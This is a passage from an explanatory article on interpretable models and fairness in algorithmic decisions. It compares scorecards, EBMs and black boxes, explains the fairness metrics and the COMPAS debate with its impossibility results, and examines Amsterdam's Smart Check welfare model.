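Both versions give every applicant the same score, but only this one has a separate term for residence. A reader therefore has to look at a feature's curve together with its pair terms. Without its pair term, this version is the linear fit that LIME produced when all eight possible applicants were weighted equally. That fit missed the refused applicant's score by 5 points, and the pair term makes up the difference.

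### What a reader can check

| Model | What a reader can check |
|---|---|
| Scorecard | Recalculate a score by hand and see how many points any change would bring |
| Rule list | Find the one rule that decided a case, and confirm that no earlier rule fits |
| Decision tree | Follow any possible applicant to an outcome, and count how many people from each group end up there |
| EBM | Add up one person's terms to get the exact score, and look for curves that bend the wrong way, such as a risk of default that rises with income |

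A post-hoc explanation of one decision doesn't allow such checks on other people's cases, or show which facts never matter. For example, anyone could tell apart the two invented lenders with identical SHAP values if they published their formulas. Readers of a published formula can also allow for what it leaves out. COMPAS leaves out the seriousness of the current crime, and Rudin suspects that many judges don't know this.

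A bank that used a scorecard would still have to write the applicant an explanation, because providing a complex formula alone does not satisfy the GDPR. But it could take its reasons directly from the lines on which the applicant lost points, without a second program to estimate them.

### How much accuracy do readable models lose?

Rudin rejects the common belief that a readable model must be less accurate, at least for tables of data with meaningful features. In 2018, the credit-scoring company FICO ran a competition in which entrants had to build a black box to predict defaults and then explain it. Interpretable models did as well as the black boxes, and an additive model (the family that includes EBMs) won one of the prizes. Rudin also worked on predicting failures in New York City's power grid, where algorithms differed in performance by at most 1% on a fixed dataset. The team gained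 more by using its readable models to find and correct faults in the data.

Recent comparisons are larger. *Complexity-Budgeted, Interaction-Aware Interpretable Model for Tabular Data* (Krishnamoorthy, 2026) tested six models on 24 real datasets, including credit, health and marketing data. It scored them by AUC, which for a credit model is the chance that it rates a random defaulter as riskier than a random person who repaid. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect model scores 1. The black boxes, LightGBM and XGBoost, each combine many small decision trees, and each new tree corrects errors left by the earlier ones.

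| Model | Average AUC | Average number of parts to inspect |
|---|---|---|
| LightGBM | 0.9094 | 3,051 |
| EBM | 0.9080 | 2,278 |
| XGBoost | 0.9079 | 1,674 |
| RuleFit, a weighted set of rules | 0.9003 | 133 |
| Krishnamoorthy's two compact models | 0.9002 and 0.8980 | 140 and 134 |

Out of every 10,000 pairs, the EBM ordered about 14 fewer correctly than LightGBM did, and the compact models about 90 to 115 fewer. *Challenging the Performance-Interpretability Trade-Off* (Kruschel, Hambauer and colleagues, 2026) also compared additive models with black boxes. Billa, Orlandi and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope*, regard the results as strong evidence against the presumed trade-off.

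*Tabular foundation models* have changed how black boxes compare with simpler models. These newer black boxes train on a large number of other tables, many of them artificial, before they see the user's data. *TabArena* (2025) introduced a public leaderboard for tabular data in June 2025. At the time, ordinary neural networks and boosted trees led it, and linear models were at the bottom. *TabAbax* (2026) gives the standings for October 2026, with 99 methods tested on 51 datasets. The standings use Elo ratings, as in chess, where a lead of 400 points means odds of ten to one.

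| Method | Elo rating | Average gap to the best method on each dataset |
|---|---|---|
| Kumo-Tabular, a foundation model | 1,957 | 4.4% |
| LightGBM | 1,411 | 17.1% |
| XGBoost | 1,359 | 17.8% |
| EBM | 1,254 | 20.6% |
| Linear model | 988 | 33.8% |

These ratings imply that XGBoost would beat an EBM on about 65% of datasets, and that Kumo-Tabular would beat it on about 98%. The last column shows that the EBM is not far behind XGBoost, but both are well behind the best new models. *Light-Weight Benchmarks Reveal the Hidden Hardware Cost of Zero-Shot Tabular Foundation Models* (2025) found that foundation models were typically less than one percentage point more accurate than boosted trees on four datasets. However, it tested an earlier generation of foundation models, and one of the models it tested, TabICL, now ranks below XGBoost on the leaderboard.

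Rudin's claim therefore still holds fairly well against boosted trees, but no longer against the most accurate models available. A lender would have to measure the accuracy gap on its own data, since an average over 51 datasets is weak evidence about any one of them.

### Why a simple model is often among the good ones

Rudin also gives a reason to expect that accurate simple models exist. Data are finite and noisy, so many different models fit them almost equally well. With 1,000 test cases, for example, chance alone typically moves the measured accuracy of a model that is right 80% of the time by more than one percentage point. Rudin calls the models within some small margin of the best one the *Rashomon set*. If this set is large and varied, a simpler function can probably approximate some of its members closely enough to belong to the set too. The predictive multiplicity that makes individual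 decisions look arbitrary therefore also lets developers choose a readable model.

Rudin acknowledges that this is a plausibility argument. A large set of models could contain no simple one. *Enhancing AI Interpretability with Localised Architectures* (2026) points out that additive models lose accuracy when the outcome depends mainly on combinations of many features. An EBM with pair terms would miss a pattern that appears only when three facts occur together.

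Finding the simple model can also take work. Billa and colleagues compared interpretable methods on 216 datasets. Explainable boosting machines did best overall, but for yes-or-no outcomes most of the other methods had no consistent ranking. The properties of a dataset did not reliably predict which method would perform best, so a developer has to try several. An algorithm that searches for the smallest accurate decision tree took about 100 times as long to train as an ordinary tree method. Rudin thinks the extra time is worth spending to avoid a flawed model when the stakes are high.

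### Readable rules can still be unfair

Anyone can see that Rudin's rule list treats 19-year-old men and women with no record differently, because sex is in the first rule. Indirect discrimination is harder to spot. The loan model's residence term is just as easy to read, but it doesn't show who the newcomers are. Amsterdam tested a readable model for selecting welfare applications to investigate and still found that it treated groups unequally.

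Even a simple model's features may be opaque. A scorecard that includes a "credit agency score" contains a black box, and a "steady income" feature hides the decision to code a freelance translator as not having one. Pollack, Daillak and colleagues (2026), in *When Should AI Decide, Defer, and Deviate?*, built readable rules for allocating donated kidneys, but many of those rules depend on an index that already combines several facts about the donor. The models also learned rules about donors under 65 centimetres tall, though the real cause may be that these donors were under two years old.

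Size is another problem. Rudin cites the psychological finding that people can handle about five to nine items at once. Krishnamoorthy's average EBM had 2,278 table entries. This count overstates the difficulty, because a reader can take in a curve with a hundred entries as one picture, but nobody could predict the model's outputs without a computer. The compact models had about 135 parts, and many of RuleFit's rules probably have three or four conditions each. The EBM, which is the interpretable model closest to the black boxes in accuracy, is therefore also the hardest to read as a whole. An auditor can still check it one curve at a time, but an applicant would be better off with a scorecard.

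### Text, images and language models

A short list of rules about a photograph's pixels would mean nothing to anyone. Rudin describes a partial substitute, a neural network that identifies a bird by comparing parts of the picture with parts of its training pictures, such as a typical sparrow's head or throat. The network chooses a species by adding up the weighted similarities, so the comparisons are part of its actual calculation. Such networks have been about as accurate as the networks they were adapted from. A reader can see which two patches were matched, but not why the network rated them as similar.

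Large language models (LLMs) have no comparable substitute. In *Beyond Post-hoc Explanation*, Leonelli (2026) writes, "One cannot replace an LLM with a decision tree". Leonelli proposes leaving the final reasoning to a readable model instead. In one example, an LLM reads a benefit claim and extracts facts such as employment status, income and residency. A *Bayesian network*, a diagram of how the probability of each fact depends on others, then works out whether the claimant is eligible. Experts would design the network in advance, and a claimant could challenge any part of it.

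But the language model still has to translate messy documents into the network's categories, and Leonelli treats this step as unsolved. The freelance translator's application went wrong at this step. The network could detect a combination of facts that made no sense, but "no steady income" would look normal.

### Why companies may prefer a black box

A simple model does not help outsiders if it is kept secret. According to its documentation, COMPAS would be interpretable if its owner published it. But a company that charges for each prediction would lose its business if customers could calculate the predictions themselves, and Rudin sees no obvious way to make money from a rule list that anyone can copy. She suggests paying developers a lump sum for models that they then release to the public.

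Companies also argue that secrecy stops people from gaming a score. Rudin replies that a good score should be hard to game, because anything that improves it should also make the person a better risk. Her argument is convincing for paying off debts but less so for length of residence, since staying at one address to gain 20 points does not make anyone more likely to repay.

### When lost accuracy costs people

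The best argument for a black box is that it can be more accurate, and mistakes harm people too. In the United States, nearly 30% of the kidneys that surgeons recover from deceased donors never reach a patient. Officials offer each kidney to patients in order of priority, and it may deteriorate before anyone accepts it. They can offer a hard-to-place kidney out of order, but this is unfair to the patients they pass over. Pollack and colleagues trained models to predict whether someone would accept a kidney within the first 100 offers. On 21,574 test kidneys, a single decision tree was right 78.8% of the time, and XGBoost, a black box, was right 81.5% of the time.

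They then built a system that combines a decision tree with a set of readable rules and passes the 6.5% of cases these cannot settle to XGBoost. Of 2,738 discarded kidneys that were not in the lowest quality range, this system would have flagged 1,920 for faster placement, compared with 2,079 for XGBoost alone. Not every flagged kidney would have been transplanted, but a patient who could have received one of the additional 159 might reasonably prefer XGBoost, even though it is a black box.

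However, these figures measure how well the models predict past decisions, some of which may have been wrong. An AI agent compared the system's 113 rules with medical research and suggested reversing eight of them. Six of the eight treated kidneys from donors with acute kidney injury as hard to place, although recent studies suggest that such transplants can do well. Doctors have yet to confirm these suggestions. XGBoost was trained on the same decisions and may have learned the same patterns, but nobody can find them by reading its trees.

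Much of the lost accuracy also seems avoidable. About two-thirds of the extra cost of errors came from the 14.2% of kidneys for which only one of the two readable models was confident. If XGBoost also decided those cases, readable rules would still decide 79.4% of cases, with both models in agreement.

Rudin proposes that for some high-stakes decisions, the law should forbid a black box if an interpretable model performs equally well. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021) describes a version in which the deployer must prove that no interpretable model has similar accuracy. That would be very hard to prove, because failing to find such a model doesn't show that none exists. Rudin's weaker proposal is more practical. It would require anyone introducing a black box to report how accurate interpretable methods are on the same task. A hospital could then weigh the 159 kidneys against the value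 of rules that its doctors can correct, and a bank would have to disclose if its black box was barely more accurate than an interpretable model.

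## What do fairness algorithms change, and what can they not satisfy?

Fairness metrics measure how a model's results differ between groups, which even a published loan formula does not show. Fairness algorithms can improve a model's score on a chosen metric, but in most realistic cases no algorithm can satisfy all the metrics at once.

### What to compare

Most metrics require sorting each group's members by what the model predicted and what then happened. A *positive* is a prediction that some event will occur, such as a new arrest or the repayment of a loan. The sorting gives four counts for each group: true positives (TP), false positives (FP), true negatives (TN) and false negatives (FN).

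| Metric | Figure that must be equal in both groups | Complaint it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Demographic parity | (TP + FP) / everyone in the group | "The bank approves fewer people like me." |
| Equal false positive rates | FP / (FP + TN) | "I stayed out of trouble, but people like me are more likely to get a high-risk label anyway." |
| Equal false negative rates | FN / (FN + TP) | "I would have repaid, but the bank is more likely to turn down good borrowers like me." |
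| Equal predictive value | TP / (TP + FP) | "A high-risk label exaggerates the danger from people like me." |

Suppose a bank approved 36 of 60 men and 12 of 40 women. The approval rates are 60% and 30%, so the bank violates demographic parity. Because the women's rate is half the men's, the bank would also fail the American "80% rule", which *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (Hardt, Price and Srebro, 2016) describes as a limit on how far one group's rate may fall below another's.

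Demographic parity doesn't depend on who would have repaid. This makes it easy to check, but it also lets the bank pass by picking reliable borrowers among the men and choosing women at random. Hardt and colleagues also object that if the groups repay at different rates, even a model that predicted every repayment correctly would fail the test.

Comparing error rates avoids this problem because each rate covers only people whose outcomes were the same. Hardt and colleagues call a decision rule fair under *equalized odds* when both error rates match across groups. Their weaker standard, *equal opportunity*, requires only that people who would repay have the same chance of a loan in each group.

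Predictive value matters most to whoever acts on the prediction. If 60% of the people with a high-risk label are later arrested, a judge will want that rate to hold for every group. *Calibration* extends this requirement to each score, so that a 7 out of 10 means the same risk in every group.

### Changing the data

Deleting the protected feature may not make a model fair, because other features can reveal the same information. Length of residence, for example, may reveal ethnicity. Correction methods therefore use group membership to change the training data, the training objective or the decision thresholds.

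*Reweighing*, a method from Kamiran and Calders, changes how much each past case counts in training. Everyone with the same group and outcome gets the same weight:

weight = P(group) · P(outcome) / P(group and outcome)

P means the share of past cases. The top of the fraction is the share that a combination of group and outcome would have if the two were unrelated, and the bottom is its actual share. In the bank's records, 60% of applicants are men and 48% of applicants got a loan. If sex made no difference, approved men would make up 0.6 × 0.48 = 28.8% of the records. They actually make up 36%, so each approved man gets a weight of 28.8 / 36 = 0.8.

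| | Actual number | Number if sex made no difference | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approved men | 36 | 28.8 | 0.8 |
| Refused men | 24 | 31.2 | 1.3 |
| Approved women | 12 | 19.2 | 1.6 |
| Refused women | 28 | 20.8 | about 0.74 |

After weighting, approvals count for 28.8 out of 60 among the men and 19.2 out of 40 among the women, or 48% for both. The bank's past decisions stay the same, but a mistake about an approved woman now counts twice as much in training as one about an approved man. *BiMi Sheets* (2025), a collection of information sheets on such methods, notes that reweighing works with any model that can use weights. For other models, a developer can draw a new training set in which cases with higher weights appear more often, as *Through the Data Management Lens* (2021) describes.

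The weights balance the records but do not guarantee that the new model's decisions will be balanced, and they can do harm. Ionescu, Hernandez and colleagues (2026), in *Reweighting is not Harmless*, tested the method on 3,000 simulated datasets in which a model had to find people with a condition such as postpartum depression. In one setting, the condition affected 13.5% of a minority group and 10% of the majority. Reweighing brought the groups' false negative rates closer together, but about three-quarters of that change came from missing more cases in the minority. The minority's false negative rate rose by 6 percentage points, which meant about 82 more missed cases per 10,000 members.

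The minority made up 20% of the data, so the condition affected 10.7% of people overall. The formula therefore gave a minority patient with the condition a weight of 0.107 / 0.135, or about 0.79, and the model learned to find such patients less often. Overall accuracy hardly changed, so a developer who checked only accuracy and the gap between the groups would have thought the correction had done no harm.

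### Changing the training objective

A developer can also make unfairness count against the model during training. Fazelpour (2024), in *Disciplining deliberation*, describes two versions, one that imposes a fairness limit and one that adds a penalty. With a penalty, the training program looks for the model that minimises

(share of past cases the model gets wrong) + η · (gap between the groups)

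Any of the metrics above can measure the gap, and η sets how much the gap matters. Suppose one model is wrong about 10% of cases and has a gap of 20 percentage points, while another is wrong about 12% and has a gap of 5. At η = 0.1, their totals are 0.12 and 0.125, so the program selects the more accurate model. At η = 0.2, the totals are 0.14 and 0.13, so it selects the fairer one. The data don't determine η, so whoever sets it decides how much accuracy to give up for a smaller gap.

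A fairness constraint may not make a model less accurate. Fazelpour points out that different models can be about equally accurate, which is called predictive multiplicity, so one of the most accurate models may also be fair. The constraint does leave fewer models to choose from, so the best remaining model can match the best one overall in fitting the training data but can't exceed it.

### Changing the thresholds

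Hardt and colleagues propose leaving the model unchanged and adjusting the scores that people need for approval. To achieve equal opportunity, a bank would look at past borrowers who repaid. Suppose approval requires a score of 60, which 80% of the men in this group reached but only 60% of the women did. The bank could lower the women's threshold to a score that 80% of these women reached. This is much simpler than retraining the model, but the bank has to know whether each applicant is a man or a woman when it decides.

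Equalized odds is harder to achieve, because using one threshold per group to equalise one error rate will usually leave the other unequal. Hardt and colleagues solve this with two thresholds per group and a lottery for people who score between them, so someone refused by the lottery could be given no better reason than chance.

"Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning" tests these rules on 301,536 American credit scores from 2003, with race as the protected feature. It assumes that a lender makes money on people with at least an 82% chance of not defaulting, and compares the profit under each rule with the profit of a lender that chooses the most profitable threshold for each group.

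| Rule | Share of the maximum profit |
|---|---|
| Same threshold for everyone | 99.3% |
| Equal opportunity | 92.8% |
| Equalized odds | 80.2% |
| Demographic parity | 69.8% |

Among people who would not default, Black people were much less likely than white people to qualify for a loan when everyone faced the same threshold, and more likely to qualify under demographic parity. Equalized odds cost the lender more than equal opportunity did because it does not let the lender benefit from predicting more accurately for some groups than for others.

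These figures are better for comparing the rules than for predicting a bank's losses, because the study counted a default on any of a person's accounts. At the usual cutoff for good loan terms, about 18% of people defaulted on at least one account, but only about 2% would default on a particular new loan.

Hardt and colleagues argue that their approach also improves incentives. A lender that predicts poorly for a small group can normally refuse its members, but equal opportunity makes the lender bear the cost of its poor predictions, which gives it a reason to collect better data. However, separate thresholds for each group use the protected feature directly, which banks in Finland, for example, may do only with a legal justification.

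### The COMPAS dispute

The best-known conflict between fairness metrics began in May 2016, when the American news organisation ProPublica published *Machine Bias*, an investigation of the COMPAS risk score. COMPAS rates defendants from 1 to 10 on their risk of committing another crime. ProPublica used a public-records request to get two years of scores from Broward County, Florida, where officials mainly used them to decide whom to release before trial. It checked which defendants were arrested again within two years, and treated any score of 5 or more as a prediction of a new arrest. ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* gives the counts.

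| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| No new arrest, score 1–4 | 990 | 1,139 |
| No new arrest, score 5–10 | 805 | 349 |
| New arrest, score 1–4 | 532 | 461 |
| New arrest, score 5–10 | 1,369 | 505 |
| False positive rate | 45% | 23% |
| False negative rate | 28% | 48% |
| Predictive value | 63% | 59% |

ProPublica found that among people with no new arrest, Black defendants were nearly twice as likely as white defendants to have had a higher-risk score. Among people with a new arrest, white defendants were more likely to have had a low score. Black defendants were also 45% more likely to get a higher score than white defendants with similar criminal records, ages and later arrests.

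Northpointe, the company behind COMPAS, replied that the score was unbiased because it was equally predictive for both groups. A higher-risk score meant roughly a 60% chance of a new arrest, whatever the defendant's race. The company attributed the unequal error rates to the groups' different distributions of scores, and said those rates were of no practical use to people working in criminal justice. Predictive value is more useful than error rates to a judge, who does not know in advance who will be arrested again.

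ProPublica answered that things look different to a defendant whom the software has wrongly labelled a future criminal. COMPAS had put 59% of Black defendants in the higher-risk category, but only 51% of Black defendants were arrested again. For white defendants, the figures were 35% and 39%. The statistician Andrew Gelman told ProPublica that a system might be unbiased from the sentencer's point of view and biased from the defendant's.

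In *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited*, Barenstein (2019) found that ProPublica had mishandled a cutoff date, an error neither side had noticed. It raised the share of people in the data who were arrested again from 36.2% to 45.1%. This affected the predictive values but barely changed the false positive and false negative rates, so ProPublica's main finding held.

Meanwhile, a Wisconsin defendant, Eric Loomis, was challenging COMPAS in court. Prosecutors said he had driven the car in a drive-by shooting. Loomis denied this but pleaded guilty to two lesser charges, fleeing an officer and driving a car without its owner's consent. His sentencing report included COMPAS scores that rated him high risk. It also warned that such scores were meant to identify people who could benefit from interventions, not to decide whether to imprison someone or how severe a sentence should be. The trial judge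 cited the scores among other reasons for refusing probation, and sentenced Loomis to six years in prison and five years of supervision.

Loomis argued that he could not check the accuracy of his score because Northpointe kept its method secret. He also objected that the score described groups rather than him personally, and that it took sex into account. In July 2016, the Wisconsin Supreme Court upheld his sentence in *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis*. The justices noted that Loomis could check the 21 answers about his record that accompanied the scores, even if he could not see how the software weighted them. The trial judge had also said the sentence would have been the same without COMPAS.

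The justices did restrict the use of the scores. A judge may not use one as the deciding factor in whether an offender can safely live in the community. Reports that include COMPAS scores must carry a warning to judges that the method is secret, that nobody has validated it on Wisconsin's population, and that some studies have raised questions about whether it disproportionately rates minority offenders as high risk. The justices cited ProPublica's error rates and noted that Northpointe disputed the analysis, but did not rule on who was right.

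*State v. Loomis* (2017), a comment in the *Harvard Law Review*, doubts that the warnings will help, because they do not tell judges how serious the criticisms are or, therefore, how far to discount a score. People also tend to stay close to the first number they see, even a bad one. Justice Shirley Abrahamson, who agreed with the outcome, criticised her colleagues for refusing to let Northpointe file a brief even though they had trouble understanding its product.

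### Why both sides could be right

Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, showed that ProPublica's finding followed from Northpointe's defence. The link is the *base rate*, p, the share of a group to whom the event happens. In a group of N people, p·N will be arrested again. The model correctly flags all of these except the false negatives, so

TP = (1 − FNR) · p · N

where FNR is the false negative rate. Predictive value, PPV, is TP / (TP + FP), which rearranges to

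FP = TP · (1 − PPV) / PPV

The false positive rate, FPR, is FP divided by the (1 − p)·N people who will not be arrested again. Substituting the first two equations gives

FPR = p/(1 − p) · (1 − PPV)/PPV · (1 − FNR)

If two groups have the same positive predictive value (PPV) and the same false negative rate (FNR) but different base rates, their false positive rates must differ. The false positive rate equals the odds of the base rate × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR). Suppose PPV is 0.6 and FNR is 0.4 in both groups. A base rate of 50% gives a false positive rate of 1 × 0.667 × 0.6 = 40%, while a base rate of 30% gives 0.429 × 0.667 × 0.6, or about 17%.

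| | Base rate 50% | Base rate 30% |
|---|---|---|
| Arrested again | 500 | 300 |
| Of these, flagged (60%) | 300 | 180 |
| Everyone flagged, if 60% of flags are correct | 500 | 300 |
| Wrongly flagged | 200 | 120 |
| Not arrested again | 500 | 700 |
| False positive rate | 200 / 500 = 40% | 120 / 700 = 17% |

A developer could equalize both error rates across the groups by flagging more people in the group with the lower base rate. At a false positive rate of 40%, that group would have 280 wrong flags and still 180 correct ones, so 39% of its flags would be correct, compared with 60% in the other group. A judge who knew this would have reason to give the label less weight for the group with the lower base rate.

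In the Broward County data, 51% of Black defendants and 39% of white defendants were arrested again. Chouldechova calculated that COMPAS would have had to miss about 70% of the Black defendants who were arrested again, instead of 28%, to give Black defendants the same false positive rate and predictive value as white defendants.

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a similar result for probability scores without a threshold. They wanted scores to be calibrated in each group, and people with the same outcome to have the same average score whatever their group. Both requirements can be met only if the groups have equal base rates or the model predicts every outcome perfectly.

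A little algebra shows why. Let x be the average score of people who are arrested again, and y the average score of those who are not. If the scores are calibrated, a group's average score equals its base rate:

p = p·x + (1 − p)·y, so p·(1 − x) = (1 − p)·y

If two groups have different base rates but the same x and y, both can satisfy this equation only when x = 1 and y = 0, which is perfect prediction. The proof holds for any method of calculating the scores, so it also applies to human judges who estimate risk.

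### Living with the conflict

Exact equality may be unnecessary. In the example with 1,000 people per group, the false positive rates differ by 23 percentage points. Allowing predictive value to be 65% in the group with the higher base rate and 55% in the other would change the false positive rates to about 32% and 21%, reducing the gap to 11 points. Chouldechova also found that allowing small differences in predictive value made a wide range of error rates possible for COMPAS. But Kleinberg and colleagues proved that getting very close to all their conditions at once requires nearly equal base rates or nearly perfect prediction. A compromise is therefore easier when the groups have similar base rates.

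Another response is to choose the metric according to the harm a mistake would do. Ionescu and colleagues favour equal false negative rates for many medical uses, because a missed case can be fatal, and note that false positives may matter more in criminal justice. Chouldechova thinks demographic parity suits hiring and admissions better than it suits crime prediction. This advice is sensible, but it doesn't settle cases in which the two kinds of error harm different people. A false positive may keep a harmless defendant in jail, while a false negative may free someone who then hurts somebody. Chouldechova cites estimates that a false negative costs from 2.6 to more than 15 times as much as a false positive, but ProPublica and Northpointe would still have disagreed about whose harm should come first.

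The harm also depends on what officials do with the score. Chouldechova considers a policy that gives high-risk defendants a longer sentence than low-risk ones. Among people who will not be arrested again, the average difference in sentence between the groups is

(longer sentence − shorter sentence) · (difference in false positive rates)

By ProPublica's figures, if a high-risk label added 12 months to a sentence, it would lengthen the sentences of Black defendants who did not reoffend by an average of about 2.6 months more than those of white defendants who did not reoffend. If the label added only 3 months, the difference would be about 19 days, even though the score would be the same. If it led to drug treatment or help finding work instead of a longer sentence, a false positive might even benefit the defendant.

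Not every change of policy is enough. Chouldechova also simulated a policy in which sentences rose gradually with the score, and Black defendants still got longer sentences on average for most types of offence. Changing the policy still seems the most promising response, since the theorems restrict only the scores and predictions. More generally, Fazelpour argues that a conflict between two measurements of a model doesn't prove that the values behind them conflict in practice.

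### What a metric leaves out

All the error-based metrics assume that the recorded outcome is the true one. COMPAS is supposed to predict new crimes, but the data show only arrests. According to the FBI statistics that Chouldechova cites, American police solved 46% of violent crimes and 19.4% of property crimes in 2015. Suppose half the people in each of two groups reoffend, but police catch 80% of the offenders in one group and 40% in the other. The recorded base rates would be 40% and 20%, and a score that reproduced this difference could look perfectly calibrated. Lenders have a related problem, because they learn whether someone repays only if they approve the loan.

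Whether a correction helps or harms can also depend on whether the records are biased. In the simulations by Ionescu and colleagues, reweighing hurt the minority because the condition really was more common in that group. If doctors had screened the minority less often and so missed many of its cases, the recorded rate would have been too low, and reweighing might have corrected some of the bias. A developer cannot tell from the records alone which situation applies.

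Metrics also need data on who belongs to which group. ProPublica could compare Black and white defendants because the sheriff's office recorded race, but many organisations have no such records. *Fair Machine Learning under Limited Demographically Labeled Data* (2021) tested correction methods, including reweighing, that still need some group labels, using data where only a small share had them, in some cases as little as 0.1%.

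Equal results for large groups can hide unequal results for smaller ones within them. Suppose 100 people in each of four groups apply for a loan:

| | Native-born | Foreign-born | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 80 approved | 20 approved | 100 of 200 |
| Women | 20 approved | 80 approved | 100 of 200 |
| Total | 100 of 200 | 100 of 200 | |

The approval rate is 50% for men, women, native-born people and foreign-born people, so the bank satisfies demographic parity for both sex and origin. Yet foreign-born men and native-born women are a quarter as likely to get a loan as native-born men and foreign-born women. An auditor would find this by checking every combination of sex and origin, but the groups shrink as the auditor adds characteristics. In a group of ten people, a single decision changes the approval rate by ten percentage points, so it is hard to tell discrimination from chance.

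A fairness metric describes outcomes but does not explain the logic that produced them, which is what interpretability is for. Hardt and colleagues proved this limit for every metric that uses only a person's group, score and outcome. They constructed two lending models. One scores people on their finances and adjusts for their group, perhaps through the language they speak at home. The other uses only income, which happens to differ between the groups. Many people would call only the first discriminatory, but group, score and outcome are related in exactly the same way in both models, so every such metric gives them the same result. Hardt and colleagues would therefore treat a bad result as a reason to investigate, but not a good one as proof of fairness.

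A model can also treat people differently in its reasoning even when their outcomes are the same. *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (Popoola and Sheppard, 2026) gives the example of two loan applicants who are identical except for their protected group. The model approves both, but it counts debt more heavily against one and gives the other more credit for income. Comparing approval rates would not reveal this difference.

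The bank could approve the same share of applicants from every ethnic group and still have the freelance translator wrongly recorded as having no steady income. The translator would not learn about this error from a fairness metric either.

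## What happened when fairness tools were put to use?

Amsterdam has used fairness tools on welfare applicants, New York City on job applicants, and US lenders on credit applicants. Amsterdam corrected a model's bias, and New York ordered employers to publish a fairness metric. US lenders had a legal reason to look for fairer models, but a federal regulator withdrew much of it in 2026.

### Amsterdam's Smart Check

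Dutch officials had good reason to be careful. Their national government had used an algorithm to look for fraud in child care benefits and wrongly accused nearly 35,000 parents, most of them migrants or the children of migrants. The government resigned over the scandal in 2021.

Amsterdam began designing Smart Check in 2019. The city wanted to investigate fewer welfare applicants, find more errors among those it did investigate, avoid bias against vulnerable groups and do better than its own caseworkers. It projected savings of €2.4 million a year. The journalists' group Lighthouse Reports, *MIT Technology Review* and the Dutch newspaper *Trouw* later investigated the project. The city gave them several versions of the model and ran their tests on data that privacy law prevented it from sharing. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*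 presents the calculations, and the Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025) covers the project more broadly.

Smart Check was meant to replace the caseworker who reads each application and decides whether to send it to an investigator. A flagged application was not automatically rejected, but investigators can demand bank records, summon applicants and visit their homes, and the money may come late. According to the city's figures, more than half of these investigations find no wrongdoing.

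The model was an explainable boosting machine, which is readable because it adds up a curve for each feature. It had 15 features, including earlier benefit claims, total assets and the number of addresses on file. The developers left out gender, nationality and age, as well as postal codes, which can reveal ethnicity. An application that scored above 0.56 went to an investigator.

The training data were 3,400 past investigations. Investigators had labelled more than half of them "investigation worthy", whereas caseworkers normally flagged only about 7% of beneficiaries. The city admitted that the labels depended on subjective judgement.

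### Choosing a metric, and correcting the model

The city's chosen metric was the share of each group that the model wrongly flagged. Lighthouse calculated this and three other metrics for the original model.

| | Dutch | Non-Dutch |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Wrongly flagged, out of the whole group (the city's metric) | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Wrongly flagged, out of those not worth investigating (false positive rate) | 25.9% | 43.9% |
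| Wrong flags, out of all flags | 39.6% | 33.3% |

The first three rows show the model treating non-Dutch applicants more harshly. The last row shows the reverse, since a flag was more likely to be a mistake if the applicant was Dutch. As in the COMPAS dispute, the measures conflict because the base rates differ. The figures imply that investigators had judged about 47% of the Dutch applicants and 60% of the others to be worth investigating.

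Officials chose their metric to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly. They thought the share of wrong flags reflected the model's efficiency more than harm to vulnerable groups. Their choice still left a gap, because even if the city had cut the non-Dutch figure in the second row to 13.7%, the model would have wrongly flagged about 34% of the non-Dutch applicants who were not worth investigating, compared with 26% of the Dutch ones.

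The city then tried the model on applications from April 2021 to March 2022. Experts reinvestigated the flagged cases, with no consequences for the applicants. On the city's metric, the model was about 30% more likely to wrongly flag people without Dutch citizenship than Dutch citizens, and almost twice as likely to wrongly flag people with a non-Western nationality as those with a Western one. It was also 14% more likely to wrongly flag men than women. The city had checked its caseworkers in the same way, which few organisations do. It found that they wrongly flagged women and Dutch nationals more often than others.

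To correct the model, the developers reweighted the training data. They gave less weight to cases worth investigating if the applicant had a non-Western nationality and more if the applicant had a Western one. They did the reverse for cases not worth investigating. The model then wrongly flagged almost the same share of Western and non-Western applicants. In internal tests, it was 20% more accurate than caseworkers at identifying applications worth investigating.

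The correction substantially widened the gap in the share of flags that were wrong. It also left full-time parents, whom the original model already wrongly flagged more often than other applicants, even worse off by comparison. The city hadn't looked at parents at all. The theorems rule out equality on every metric at once when base rates differ, but a more accurate model can sometimes narrow several gaps together, so Lighthouse slightly overstates the case when it describes such trade-offs as mathematically guaranteed. Reweighing the same 3,400 cases was unlikely to narrow several gaps because it gave the model no new information.

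### The live pilot

From June to August 2023, the city ran the corrected model on nearly 1,600 real applications. The bias came back in the opposite direction. Women were 22% more likely than men to be wrongly flagged, and Dutch applicants were more likely to be wrongly flagged than non-Dutch ones. The model also sent more people to investigators instead of fewer, and was hardly better than caseworkers at finding applications that deserved investigation. The two accounts conflict on how reliable that comparison is. According to the Pulitzer Center's article, a person reviewed each application alongside the model, while Lighthouse reports that the model had fully replaced the caseworkers, so the city could no longer compare their biases.

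The rise in investigations is the easier result to explain. Suppose that 7% of new applications are worth investigating and that the model makes errors at the same rates as it did for Dutch applicants in the table. Out of 1,000 applications, it would correctly flag about 31 of the 70 worth investigating and wrongly flag about 240 of the other 930. Nearly nine in ten flags would then be wrong, compared with four in ten in the table, because a much larger share of the applications would not be worth investigating. Lighthouse thinks the threshold was too low and that the city could easily have raised it.

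Nobody has fully explained the reversed bias. Chance may have played a part, depending on how many people the model wrongly flagged. If half the applicants were women and the model wrongly flagged 10% of all applicants, a 22% gap would mean about 88 women and 72 men, and chance alone would produce a gap that large in nearly one pilot in five. If it wrongly flagged 30%, the gap would mean about 264 women and 216 men, and chance alone would produce it in only about one pilot in a hundred. The labels may also have contributed. A flag counts as wrong only if an investigator finds nothing worth pursuing, so if investigators were quicker to find fault with foreign applicants, more of the flags on Dutch applicants would look like mistakes. The pilot's bias was also in the same direction as the caseworkers' bias.

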